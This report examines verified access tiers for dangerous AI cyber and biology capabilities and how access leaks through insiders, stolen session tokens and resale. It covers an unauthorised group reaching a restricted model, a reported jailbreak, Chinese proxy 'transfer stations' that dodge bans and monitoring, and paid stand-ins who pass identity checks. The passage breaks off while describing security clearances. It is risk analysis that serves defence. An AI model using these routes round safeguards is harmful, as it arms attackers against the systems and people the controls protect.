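# Insider Threats, Stolen Credentials and Resale in Verified Access Tiers for Dangerous AI Capabilities

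## What are verified access tiers, and who is let in?

A verified access tier gives approved users AI capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. As of December 2026, the main examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both run separate tiers for cybersecurity and biology, two fields in which their newest models could help someone do serious damage. Approved users include security firms, software companies, operators of power and water systems, public agencies and, in the tiers that unlock less, independent researchers. Vetting limits who gets access, but it does much less to control what happens afterwards, when an approved employee may abuse the access, a thief may take over an account, or a customer may resell its access.

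These tiers are less than a year old. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June the labs were converging on selective access as a strategy and had begun to influence which defenders get the best tools.

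### The same request from two people

Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks a model to find a flaw in the program that stores patient records, and then to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. The engineer wants the exploit to prove that the flaw is real and later to check whether the repair worked, but an extortionist who plans to lock up the same records would make the same request.

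If a developer judges a request only by its wording, refusing it hampers the engineer and answering it helps the extortionist. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) attributes this problem to safety systems having no trustworthy evidence of who is making a request or why. It proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and opening particular categories of knowledge to users who pass a check matched to the danger. In its example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need proof of identity, and material on viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. Such checks can do less than the title promises, because a certificate is evidence of training and tells a developer little about intent.

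The wider policy is called differential access, in which developers deliberately give defenders an advantage in access to AI capabilities. Ee and colleagues (2025) set it out for cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design*. Depending on the capability, a developer may promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. Ee and colleagues also sort defenders into groups, one of which is "low-maturity critical actors", organisations that matter a great deal to society but have weak security. This group is difficult for any access programme because its members perhaps have the strongest claim to help but are presumably also among the most likely to have a password stolen.

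### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. With approval for either tier, users get fewer refusals on security work, though some remain. The OpenAI overview recommends Blue to most security teams, for jobs such as analysing malware and checking that patches work. Blue reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for anyone without Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security, while the stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. OpenAI previously listed penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a system's defences) and exploit development among the uses of Red.

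Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18 and hold an eligible paid plan. They go through know-your-customer checks, which examine a customer's identity and business before a service starts. For individuals, these consist of a government ID, an identity check by the verification company Persona, and signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October individuals have also needed a physical security key to log in. OpenAI keeps Red for businesses, with a few exceptions.

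The size of Daybreak is hard to judge because OpenAI's overview gives no membership figure. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 firms that use its cyber models in work for their own customers, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from an unstated number of individual Blue accounts, apologised, and told their owners to apply again.

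### Anthropic's Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners, and in June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reported that the partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is the best argument for letting them in. The early members included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and the later ones included operators in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and CISA, the American civilian cyberdefence agency, reportedly got access too. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA received the model before the White House had set clear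 parameters for its use.

In October Anthropic reorganised its wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, into three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. The programme now covers Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use with safeguards that block or limit risky work. An approved user therefore has permission to use the model through an account. Anyone who takes over that account can use the model until someone closes the account, but does not get a copy of it.

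The table compares the two companies' cyber tiers, using the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work | Main security conditions | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, businesses, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Physical security key for individuals | None stated |
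| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses, with rare exceptions | Advanced security assessments, controlled research into flaws | Single sign-on; listed internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | None stated |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, confirming that reported flaws are real | Multi-factor login; short-lived keys | No default limit |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Phishing-resistant login, organisation-controlled devices, background checks | 75 |
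| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access and reviews every organisation together with the US government. The evidence it requires also depends on the applicant. A company's in-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to test them) must document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw.

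Anthropic's programme page gives no membership total either, but it caps the top tier, Specialized Access, at 25 users per organisation. If all 200 or so Glasswing organisations moved into that tier and filled every place, it would hold about 5,000 people. The real number may well be lower, since few organisations need 25 people working on attacks against power grids. It could also be higher, because Anthropic has continued to admit organisations and older members keep their previous terms for the models they already had.

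### Biology

The biology programmes follow the same pattern, though fewer details are public. OpenAI offers vetted organisations its mainline models for life-sciences work. Those that need its most capable biological model, GPT-Rosalind, must apply separately. Applicants must show who they are, where they work, that they are authorised to apply, and that the research fits their institution's mission.

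The contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* addresses insiders more directly than the public Daybreak pages do. The customer vouches that it has controls such as periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks, and that a named person is responsible for insider threats. It must also report any suspected or actual unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. That period starts only when someone at the customer notices something, so the requirement doesn't shorten the time before discovery.

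Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it published *Expanding support for scientists* in August. Neither company gives a membership figure in these announcements.

### The government's trusted partners

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, on 2 June. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participating developers also work with the government to "select trusted partners that will have early access to covered frontier models", as quoted in Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. The order disclaims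 any mandatory licensing. It mentions insider risk, but as a condition on the government's own access to the models.

Outsiders cannot say with confidence who counts as a trusted partner or what the entry requirements are. The order does not define the term, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, and the tests that decide which models the order covers are classified. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

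In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, the only customer count that has been reported. OpenAI named none of them and called the arrangement temporary. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who objected that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

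Accounts differ on whether the government decides who gets access or only advises. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites sources who expected a new White House clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to approve which companies get new models. A White House official told CNBC that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The events of June fit the sources' account better. They include the GPT-5.6 Sol list and a government directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, which the company could restore to a small group only after officials agreed.

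### One application, from form to working access

The ordinary route is easier to follow because OpenAI publishes the steps in its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. For example, an electricity company might want Daybreak Red for its security team.

An employee can start the form, but one of the company's administrators has to approve and submit it. The company may have to describe its security capabilities, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. Persona then emails the contact named on the form and runs a "know your business" check, the corporate version of an identity check. After that, OpenAI reviews eligibility and suitability itself, and a large contract does not guarantee approval.

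If OpenAI agrees, it confirms the tier, models, users and account, and sends the administrator a welcome email. The engineers don't have access yet, because every Daybreak control starts off. The company must first enforce single sign-on through its own login system. An administrator then switches Red on for a role in the company's console, and everyone in that role can use it within about ten minutes. For automated work, a separate switch covers a project in OpenAI's programming interface, and any software with that project's key can send requests.

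OpenAI suggests that a team check its access by asking the model for a working exploit of a known 2025 flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and testing it on the team's own machine. If the model writes the exploit, the vetting has succeeded. An account without proper access may get a refusal and an offer of help with defensive checks instead.

OpenAI vets the company, and the company then assigns seats, each of which gives one person or service account access. Anthropic works in the same way. It issues a grant to the organisation, which must then assign the grant to a group of its own people, as Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains. Administrators can add people later without a new application. In the two higher tiers they may add only members of the team named in the application, but for an in-house team the application asks for the team's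 name, its leader and an approximate headcount. Anthropic requires background checks for these tiers, and accepts the organisation's attestation that it has them in place.

An independent researcher who wants Anthropic's lowest tier must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. The published process describes no such check by Anthropic on an employee who joins an approved red team, even though that employee gets much stronger tools. This may be reasonable, since a power company probably knows its staff better than an AI developer could. But how well individuals are vetted then depends on their employer, and the developer mostly takes that vetting on trust.

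The organisation's status can also change what its junior users get. According to OpenAI's overview, someone with only Blue access can receive reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if they work inside an organisation approved for Red.

### Three ways for access to leak

Access can reach the wrong people in three main ways. An insider is someone with legitimate access, including a contractor's employee, who misuses it or passes it on. Compromised credentials are passwords, keys or session tokens held by someone other than their rightful holder. A session token is the data that keeps a user logged in, and anyone who copies it can often act as that user without a password. Resale means selling access to unapproved users, openly or through intermediaries.

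The definitions overlap, but a case can usually be classified by whether the rightful holder consented to the other person's use and whether anyone paid. If malware copies a session token from an engineer's laptop, the case counts as compromised credentials because the engineer did not consent, even if the thief later sells the token.

A contractor who gives friends a login so that they can try a restricted model is an insider case. This is a plausible scenario, since unapproved people have already used Mythos Preview. It looks like theft because the friends are using someone else's credentials, but the contractor agreed to share them, and it isn't resale because no money changed hands. The distinction matters because a physical security key may stop a stranger who has stolen a password, but it won't stop a contractor who plugs in the key and lets friends use the computer.

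When an employee rents out a seat, the case fits the definitions of both insider threat and resale. Resale is the more useful heading because payment gives the employee a reason to share access with strangers, who are more numerous than friends. The payments and extra traffic also leave evidence that investigators can find.

The front company is the hardest of these cases. Anthropic will consider a small testing firm that has none of the usual credentials if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can produce a redacted report, contract or client reference. Honest small firms need a path like this, but a patient impostor might try to follow it. The front company deceives the provider before approval and involves no disloyal employees or stolen passwords. If it works for a hidden client, the case is resale through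 an intermediary. An export-control official would call this diversion, the movement of a controlled item or service from an approved recipient to an unapproved one. If the owners keep the access for themselves, the vetting has failed but, strictly speaking, nothing has leaked. It still makes sense to group the two cases, since the same investigation of ownership and real purpose would expose either.

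An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists the risk that "access could be compelled" among the reasons for turning organisations down. For example, a government could order a company on its territory to hand over its access. This danger is not an insider threat, a stolen credential or a resale. The holder has not freely agreed, and perhaps nobody has paid.

Both developers encourage approved firms to sell the results of their work with the models. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak or build it into products for outsiders, but its partner firms may use the models on a customer's behalf as long as the access stays with the partner. Anthropic likewise lets approved firms run managed services in which the customer receives a finished report or patch and never prompts the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more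 defenders* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. Customers in these arrangements have no login that could leak, so the risk is concentrated at the partner, whose staff run powerful tools against many other organisations' systems.

### Residual risk

The developers do not claim that any of this is foolproof. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI writes that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work in combination with its other safeguards. The useful question is then how much risk remains, which requires a definition.

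Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after vetting and other controls. For each route it equals frequency times harm: the number of leaks to expect in a year, multiplied by the average harm that one leak does. Adding up the routes gives

R = (f₁ × h₁) + (f₂ × h₂) + (f₃ × h₃),

where f is the yearly frequency, h is the average harm, and the numbers stand for insiders, compromised credentials and resale.

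A large programme can leak regularly even if it chooses its members very well, because the frequency of leaks depends on the number of seats as well as on how trustworthy each holder is. The rough calculation for Specialized Access gave 5,000 people. If one seat in a thousand leaked each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be five leaks a year. At one in ten thousand, the expected number falls to one every two years, but if leaks occur independently, the chance of at least one in any given year is still about 39 per cent.

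Harm is harder to estimate. It should be measured as the extra damage that the restricted tier makes possible, beyond what the same person could do with public models or with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. It also grows with the detection lag, the time between the start of misuse and its discovery. An average can mislead because seats differ so much in value. A curious student who borrows a Blue account may do no harm, while a competent criminal group with a Specialized seat could cause most of the total harm by itself, and such a group has a strong incentive to seek out that seat.

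## How have unapproved users reached restricted AI models?

In the best-documented leak from a restricted AI programme, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the same day Anthropic announced the model and its restricted programme, Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later. Most of what outsiders know about theft and resale comes from the market for ordinary AI accounts, because traders sell those openly and in bulk. Only part of that evidence applies to verified tiers.

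### The Discord group and Mythos Preview

Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026), this person supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. Slashdot's discussion page *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes a longer extract, which indicates that the same person's job had made the access possible.

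The group used a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members look for information about unreleased AI models. They run bots that search the code-sharing site GitHub and other unsecured pages for details developers have left exposed. Mythos would have been an obvious target even before April, because Fortune had already revealed its existence after a security lapse left details in a public database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

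One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, which Bloomberg did not name for security reasons. The work came with permission to use Anthropic's models and the software for testing them. The group found Mythos by guessing its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models.

The guessed address explains only part of what happened, though many headlines focused on it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers gives the model an address where software can send requests. Since anyone might learn an address, the server should also check whether the account making the request may use that model. In this case, either nobody had set up such a check for Mythos or the check accepted the contractor's account. Perhaps the contractor's permission covered every model in the testing environment, including one that Anthropic had announced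 only that day. The source also told Bloomberg that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, which fits this explanation. Anthropic has not published its own explanation.

The details behind the guess came from a theft at Mercor, a startup that does AI training work for several leading developers. According to the newsletter Savvymonk, a weaker source than Bloomberg, hackers first compromised LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, and a group called Lapsus used that compromise to break into Mercor. The thieves took an estimated four terabytes of data, including source code, internal messages, contractors' passport scans and video interviews. This material included details of how Anthropic names its systems.

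Information leaked from Mercor helped the group find the model, but nobody has reported that the group used a login stolen from Mercor. This was an insider case because the login belonged to the contractor, who then opened the model to others, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

It is less clear whether the contractor should still have had a working login. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the person as currently employed by the contracting firm. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* largely endorses a summary in which the contractor's credentials "still work", which may mean that the login stayed active after the job ended. If so, closing the account on time would have prevented the leak. If the person still needed the account for work, Anthropic would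 have had to limit which models it could reach to prevent the leak.

Published accounts place the leak at a supplier that tested models for Anthropic, and none reports that a Glasswing partner gave its access away, so Anthropic's vetting of Glasswing customers would not have prevented it. A count of the people who could leak a restricted model must therefore include evaluators, contractors and the developer's staff as well as customers' authorized users.

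### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. The next day, Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) carried a spokesperson's statement that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, the company also said, while still investigating, that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond the vendor's environment.

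In April, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the company had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities, according to the technology site VKTR. Hill reported in *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* that Anthropic also had not confirmed how widely the access had spread or how long it had lasted. As of early December 2026, no outcome of the investigation appears to be public.

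The contractor is thus the only witness to what the group did with the model. The group reportedly ran no cybersecurity prompts and built things like simple websites, partly to avoid detection. This could well be true, as hobbyists who collect unreleased models have little obvious use for exploits. But the contractor also had the most to lose if the group had misused the model, and a live demonstration can prove that the group had access but not how anybody used it during the previous two weeks.

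If Anthropic had monitored only for dangerous requests, it would have found nothing odd in the group's requests for web pages. The suspicious facts were who was asking and from where. AIChief's *China suspected of Mythos breach*, a rewrite of other outlets' reporting, says that the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered it. Bloomberg's article appeared on 21 April, exactly two weeks after the announcement on 7 April, so Anthropic may have learned of the leak from journalists. If so, how long detection took depended on when a participant decided to talk to them.

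David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos. Wider access does make leaks more likely, although this one seems to have come through a supplier. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random Discord group could get it. Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that Russian, North Korean or Iranian intelligence didn't have it too.

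The incident shows that people with the right acquaintance could get access easily. This makes it more likely that a well-funded intelligence service also succeeded, but it does not show that any did. The public record would probably look the same either way, because spies do not demonstrate their access to reporters, so known leaks are likely to over-represent people who boast.

### The suspicion of Chinese access

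A more serious allegation surfaced in June, when the US government issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of the same model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person, and Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved, how it got access, or how the White House found out.

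Other reports make the allegation harder to classify. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises Semafor's reporting differently, saying that the group had used a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5 at the time, so a jailbreak would be a failure of a public model's safeguards and would not require a leaked restricted seat.

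The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*, a blog post comparing the press accounts, relays another explanation. American officials were reportedly alarmed that SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company with suspected ties to China, had received Mythos 5 through Glasswing. That concern would be about which organisation was approved. No public evidence shows that SK Telecom passed its access to anyone.

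Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their discussions of the jailbreak and the export controls. According to The CyberSec Guru's summary, the company's statement on the directive describes a narrow jailbreak that found a few minor flaws, all already known. Officials may have had intelligence they chose not to share. But the June allegation is not a second documented leak, because it has a single anonymous source, no known route of access and at least two incompatible versions. There also appears to be no public record of a later leak from a restricted tier.

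### Transfer stations

The market in ordinary accounts is much easier to observe. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described how it works in China in a 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused service to any company, wherever located, that is more than half owned by firms based in China. Chinese developers still use Claude widely, and many buy access at a discount.

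Developers in China reach Anthropic's models through what they call transfer stations (中转站). A transfer station is a server outside China that receives requests from a developer's software, forwards them to Anthropic under an account the operator controls, and returns the answers. The developer pays the operator in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Anthropic sees requests coming from the operator's account and location, and may never learn that the developer is in China.

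The operator usually gets its accounts from merchants who register or buy them in bulk. Other suppliers provide the foreign phone numbers, payment cards and internet connections that make the accounts look genuine. The operator spreads requests across these accounts and replaces accounts before or after Anthropic closes them. Its customers include individual programmers, companies, app makers, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and resell on the shopping site Taobao.

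According to Qian, the chain is hard to break because almost nobody runs all of it. When Anthropic bans a transfer station's accounts, the merchants still have stock and customers still want Claude, so a replacement can be running within hours.

Prices are typically 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones. A common rate is one yuan, or about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of use. Part of the saving comes from free trial credits, discounts meant for companies or universities, and flat-rate subscriptions that the operator splits among many customers. Some accounts are also paid for with stolen or fraudulent cards, but Qian found it difficult to verify what share.

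The same trade exists outside China. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts in the same range. Kirk is a director at Okta, which sells login security and so profits when customers worry about stolen accounts. One seller he investigated, Poison Claude, hoarded $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud service and used them to resell Anthropic's models. Its operators accidentally exposed part of the system, which showed nearly 900 active users. That number is more trustworthy than most in this market because nobody published it as an advertisement.

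Kirk also describes fraudulent sign-ups at an AI video company that offered free trials. In one month Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. The figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many produced a working account.

### Who is behind the proxies?

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Qian, Anthropic linked the network to Chinese laboratories practicing distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A White House memo in April also described "industrial-scale" campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

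Qian thinks both documents misdescribe the market. They treat proxies as a tool that a few laboratories built to copy American models, but she found a public trade that also serves professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists. Many of these customers only want a good, affordable coding assistant. Her evidence is qualitative. She drew her profiles of the participants partly from informal conversations, so they show what kinds of people take part but not in what proportions.

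The two accounts are compatible, since a laboratory or an army can buy from a market that exists mainly for other people. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported in September that users had Claude write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan. Developers have more difficulty picking out dangerous customers when many harmless ones use the same proxies.

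Qian also doubts that monitoring and bans work as well as developers expect. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, looks for patterns across many conversations and accounts, and once exposed a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam. A harmful project is much harder to spot this way when someone spreads it thinly over many proxy accounts. A ban also achieves little if the same person returns the next day through another account.

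Her argument is weaker for the higher verified tiers. A transfer station can replace an ordinary account within hours because ordinary accounts are plentiful and nearly interchangeable. A banned seat in Anthropic's Red Team Access belongs to an organisation whose approval took days or weeks, and the ban should prompt questions to that organisation. Her argument applies much better to the tiers that admit individuals.

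### People paid to pass identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some ordinary users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Qian reports that account suppliers respond by faking the document or the face with AI, or by paying real people to pass the check. Agents reportedly travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit them.

Worldcoin, which gave people a digital identity in return for a scan of their irises, provides a precedent. Traders collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30. That price suggests that a real person's cooperation can be cheap, although it is not the price of a verified Claude account.

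A paid stand-in passes the identity check with a genuine passport and a matching face. The software correctly verifies that this person exists and is present, but someone else then uses the account. The stand-in may not understand the arrangement and could later face legal trouble for what a stranger did in their name.

Individual applicants to the entry-level cyber tiers go through a similar identity check, with some further requirements. Suppliers would probably try the same method there if enough buyers wanted access. Qian does not report that they have. Her account of recruitment abroad is based on conversations and desk research, and she gives no count of cases. Only some ordinary users have to pass the identity check. Qian says she still uses Claude from mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, and has not triggered it.

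One theft in this market can also make another easier. If Savvymonk is right, the files stolen from Mercor included passport scans and recorded interviews, which a forger could use to imitate a person on camera. No public report connects the Mercor files to a faked identity check.

### What the buyers receive

Customers of a transfer station can't easily tell which model answered them. The operator may charge for an expensive Claude model, send the request to a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese one, and relabel the answer. Programmers tend to notice only on difficult tasks, when the output seems unexpectedly poor, and even then they can't prove the substitution.

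In an audit described by Qian, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security examined 17 proxies and found widespread substitution of other models for the ones advertised. On a medical benchmark, Google's official service for Gemini 2.5 scored 83.82 per cent, while what the proxies sold under that name scored 37.00 per cent. Differences in settings are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 47 percentage points.

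Sellers' advertisements for restricted models would be weak evidence for estimating leaked access, because the audit found that sellers in this market already pass off cheap models as expensive ones. The fraud would also be harder to spot with a restricted model, because few buyers have used one and know how it should perform.

A proxy's operator can also keep a copy of every request and answer. Records from coding work are especially valuable because they contain real engineering problems, the model's attempts to solve them, and signs of which attempts the customer accepted. Another developer could use these records to train a competing model. Several Chinese developers have claimed that operators sell cheap access to attract customers and make their profit from the records.

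Qian treats this claim with caution. Collections of Claude's outputs from unclear sources do circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but nobody has shown how many proxy operators sell their records or to whom. If customers used a restricted cyber model through such a proxy, the operator would also hold the unpatched flaws and working exploits in their records, so the leak would reach at least two parties, the buyer and the operator.

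### How a stolen session token defeats a login check

The usual tool for stealing logins is an infostealer, a malicious program that searches an infected computer for saved passwords and other login data. In one case from August, the victim had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game *Hearts of Iron IV*. The infostealer hidden in it took, among other things, the data that kept the victim logged in to ChatGPT.

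When a user logs in, a website normally checks a password and perhaps a second proof, such as a physical security key. If these are correct, the site sends the browser a session token. The browser attaches this token to every later request, and the site checks it instead of asking for the password or key again.

A thief who copies the token can use it in another browser, and the site will treat the thief as a user who has already logged in. A security key doesn't prevent this because it protects only the login itself. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*, which promotes a security product, gives a similar explanation and reports that some sellers offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees.

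Software often uses an API key instead of a login. The key is a long string of characters that identifies the account to be billed for requests. Programmers sometimes store it as plain text in a settings file, where an infostealer can find it. Unless the owner has restricted the key, whoever copies it can send requests at the owner's expense.

Okta examined one free sample of data that criminals posted on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. Sellers give away such samples to attract subscribers. This one came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The table gives Okta's counts for four large providers and for Cursor, an AI coding tool.

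| Provider | Different session tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Computers holding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

OpenAI is missing from the table because it stores its logins in another format. Okta counted 2,937 encrypted login tokens in that format, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to gain access by submitting it unchanged. Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

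Okta concludes that most of the infected computers held tokens related to AI, but this seems to depend on counting Google tokens, and a Google login also covers email and documents. Anthropic tokens, a clearer measure, were on about 7 per cent of the computers, and 29 per cent of those tokens had not expired. An unexpired token may still fail, since the provider or the victim's employer may have cancelled it or may accept connections only from known addresses.

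Okta's 7 per cent is the share of already infected computers that held a Claude login, not the share of Claude users who have lost their tokens. To estimate thefts from a verified tier, one would need to know how many approved users' computers become infected in a year, which cannot be worked out from Okta's sample.

The thefts cause real losses. Kirk reports that a software architect was billed in April for $25,000 of AI use he had not authorised, and that another victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. Okta reports that an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. All three thefts showed up as spending, but a thief who used a restricted model sparingly, for a few valuable exploits, would not noticeably raise the bill.

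### From bulk theft to chosen victims

Stolen login data is abundant. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Open database exposed 2 billion credential records, including session tokens* that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found roughly two billion records in a database that anyone could open. The practical problem for an attacker targeting a particular organisation is finding the few useful records.

Criminals now sell targeted searches of credentials stolen by infostealer malware. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* (2026) describes a study by the security company Flare of 470 underground forum posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Customers name a company, platform, country or type of account, and sellers search their collections for matches. Buyers often complain of invalid or duplicate results.

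A newer service describes the owner of each infected computer and lets buyers search the descriptions in ordinary language. *Cybercrime forums now sell victims’ profiles, not just their passwords* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) gives examples such as a clinic's reception desk and a computer in a defence contractor's household. The security firm Hudson Rock found several of the records on offer in its own database of infections, which suggests that at least some of them are real.

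A buyer who can't find a listing for a restricted AI account might still get one by asking sellers for logins belonging to a firm known to have access. Developers have published the names of many approved firms. The logins can also come from an employee's home computer if the employee has ever used it for work, although the higher tiers are supposed to require devices that the organisation controls.

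### Is anyone selling verified access?

There is no confirmed public case of anyone selling access to a verified cyber or biology tier. The sellers Okta and Qian describe offer ordinary models. Poison Claude, for example, advertised Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which anyone in a supported country could buy from Anthropic. Okta does not report whether any of the 404 computers with Claude tokens belonged to a member of a verified programme.

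The ordinary market is therefore an imperfect guide to verified tiers. Buyers there mostly want a cheaper version of something legal, and sellers need only an account that works for a while. An account approved for writing exploits has fewer potential buyers, who would probably pay more, and its seller would have to corrupt, steal from or impersonate an approved organisation. Methods for stealing tokens and renting identities already exist, but nobody has shown publicly how often they succeed against a verified tier.

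The absence of advertisements is only mildly reassuring. These tiers are new, and researchers who study criminal forums see only the offers posted where they can read them. A developer could also answer an open advertisement by posing as a customer, buying the access and tracing it to the account it came from, so a seller with a genuine account would do better to offer it privately to a few trusted buyers.

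## How often do cleared and vetted people betray their trust?

Verified access tiers are too new to have a measured leak rate, so any estimate has to rely on data from elsewhere. The longest public record covers US security clearances, which the government grants to people it has investigated and decided to trust with secrets. Between 1947 and 2015, roughly 0.4 to 0.8 of every million clearance holders began spying or leaking each year and were later discovered. The true rate must be higher, because some spies are never caught.

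### What a security clearance checks

An applicant fills in a questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental-health history. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For higher clearance levels, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the whole record against 13 government-wide guidelines. Heavy debts count against an applicant because they make a bribe tempting. Close relatives abroad also count against an applicant because a foreign government could threaten those relatives. Lying on the form can count more heavily than the fact the applicant was trying to hide.

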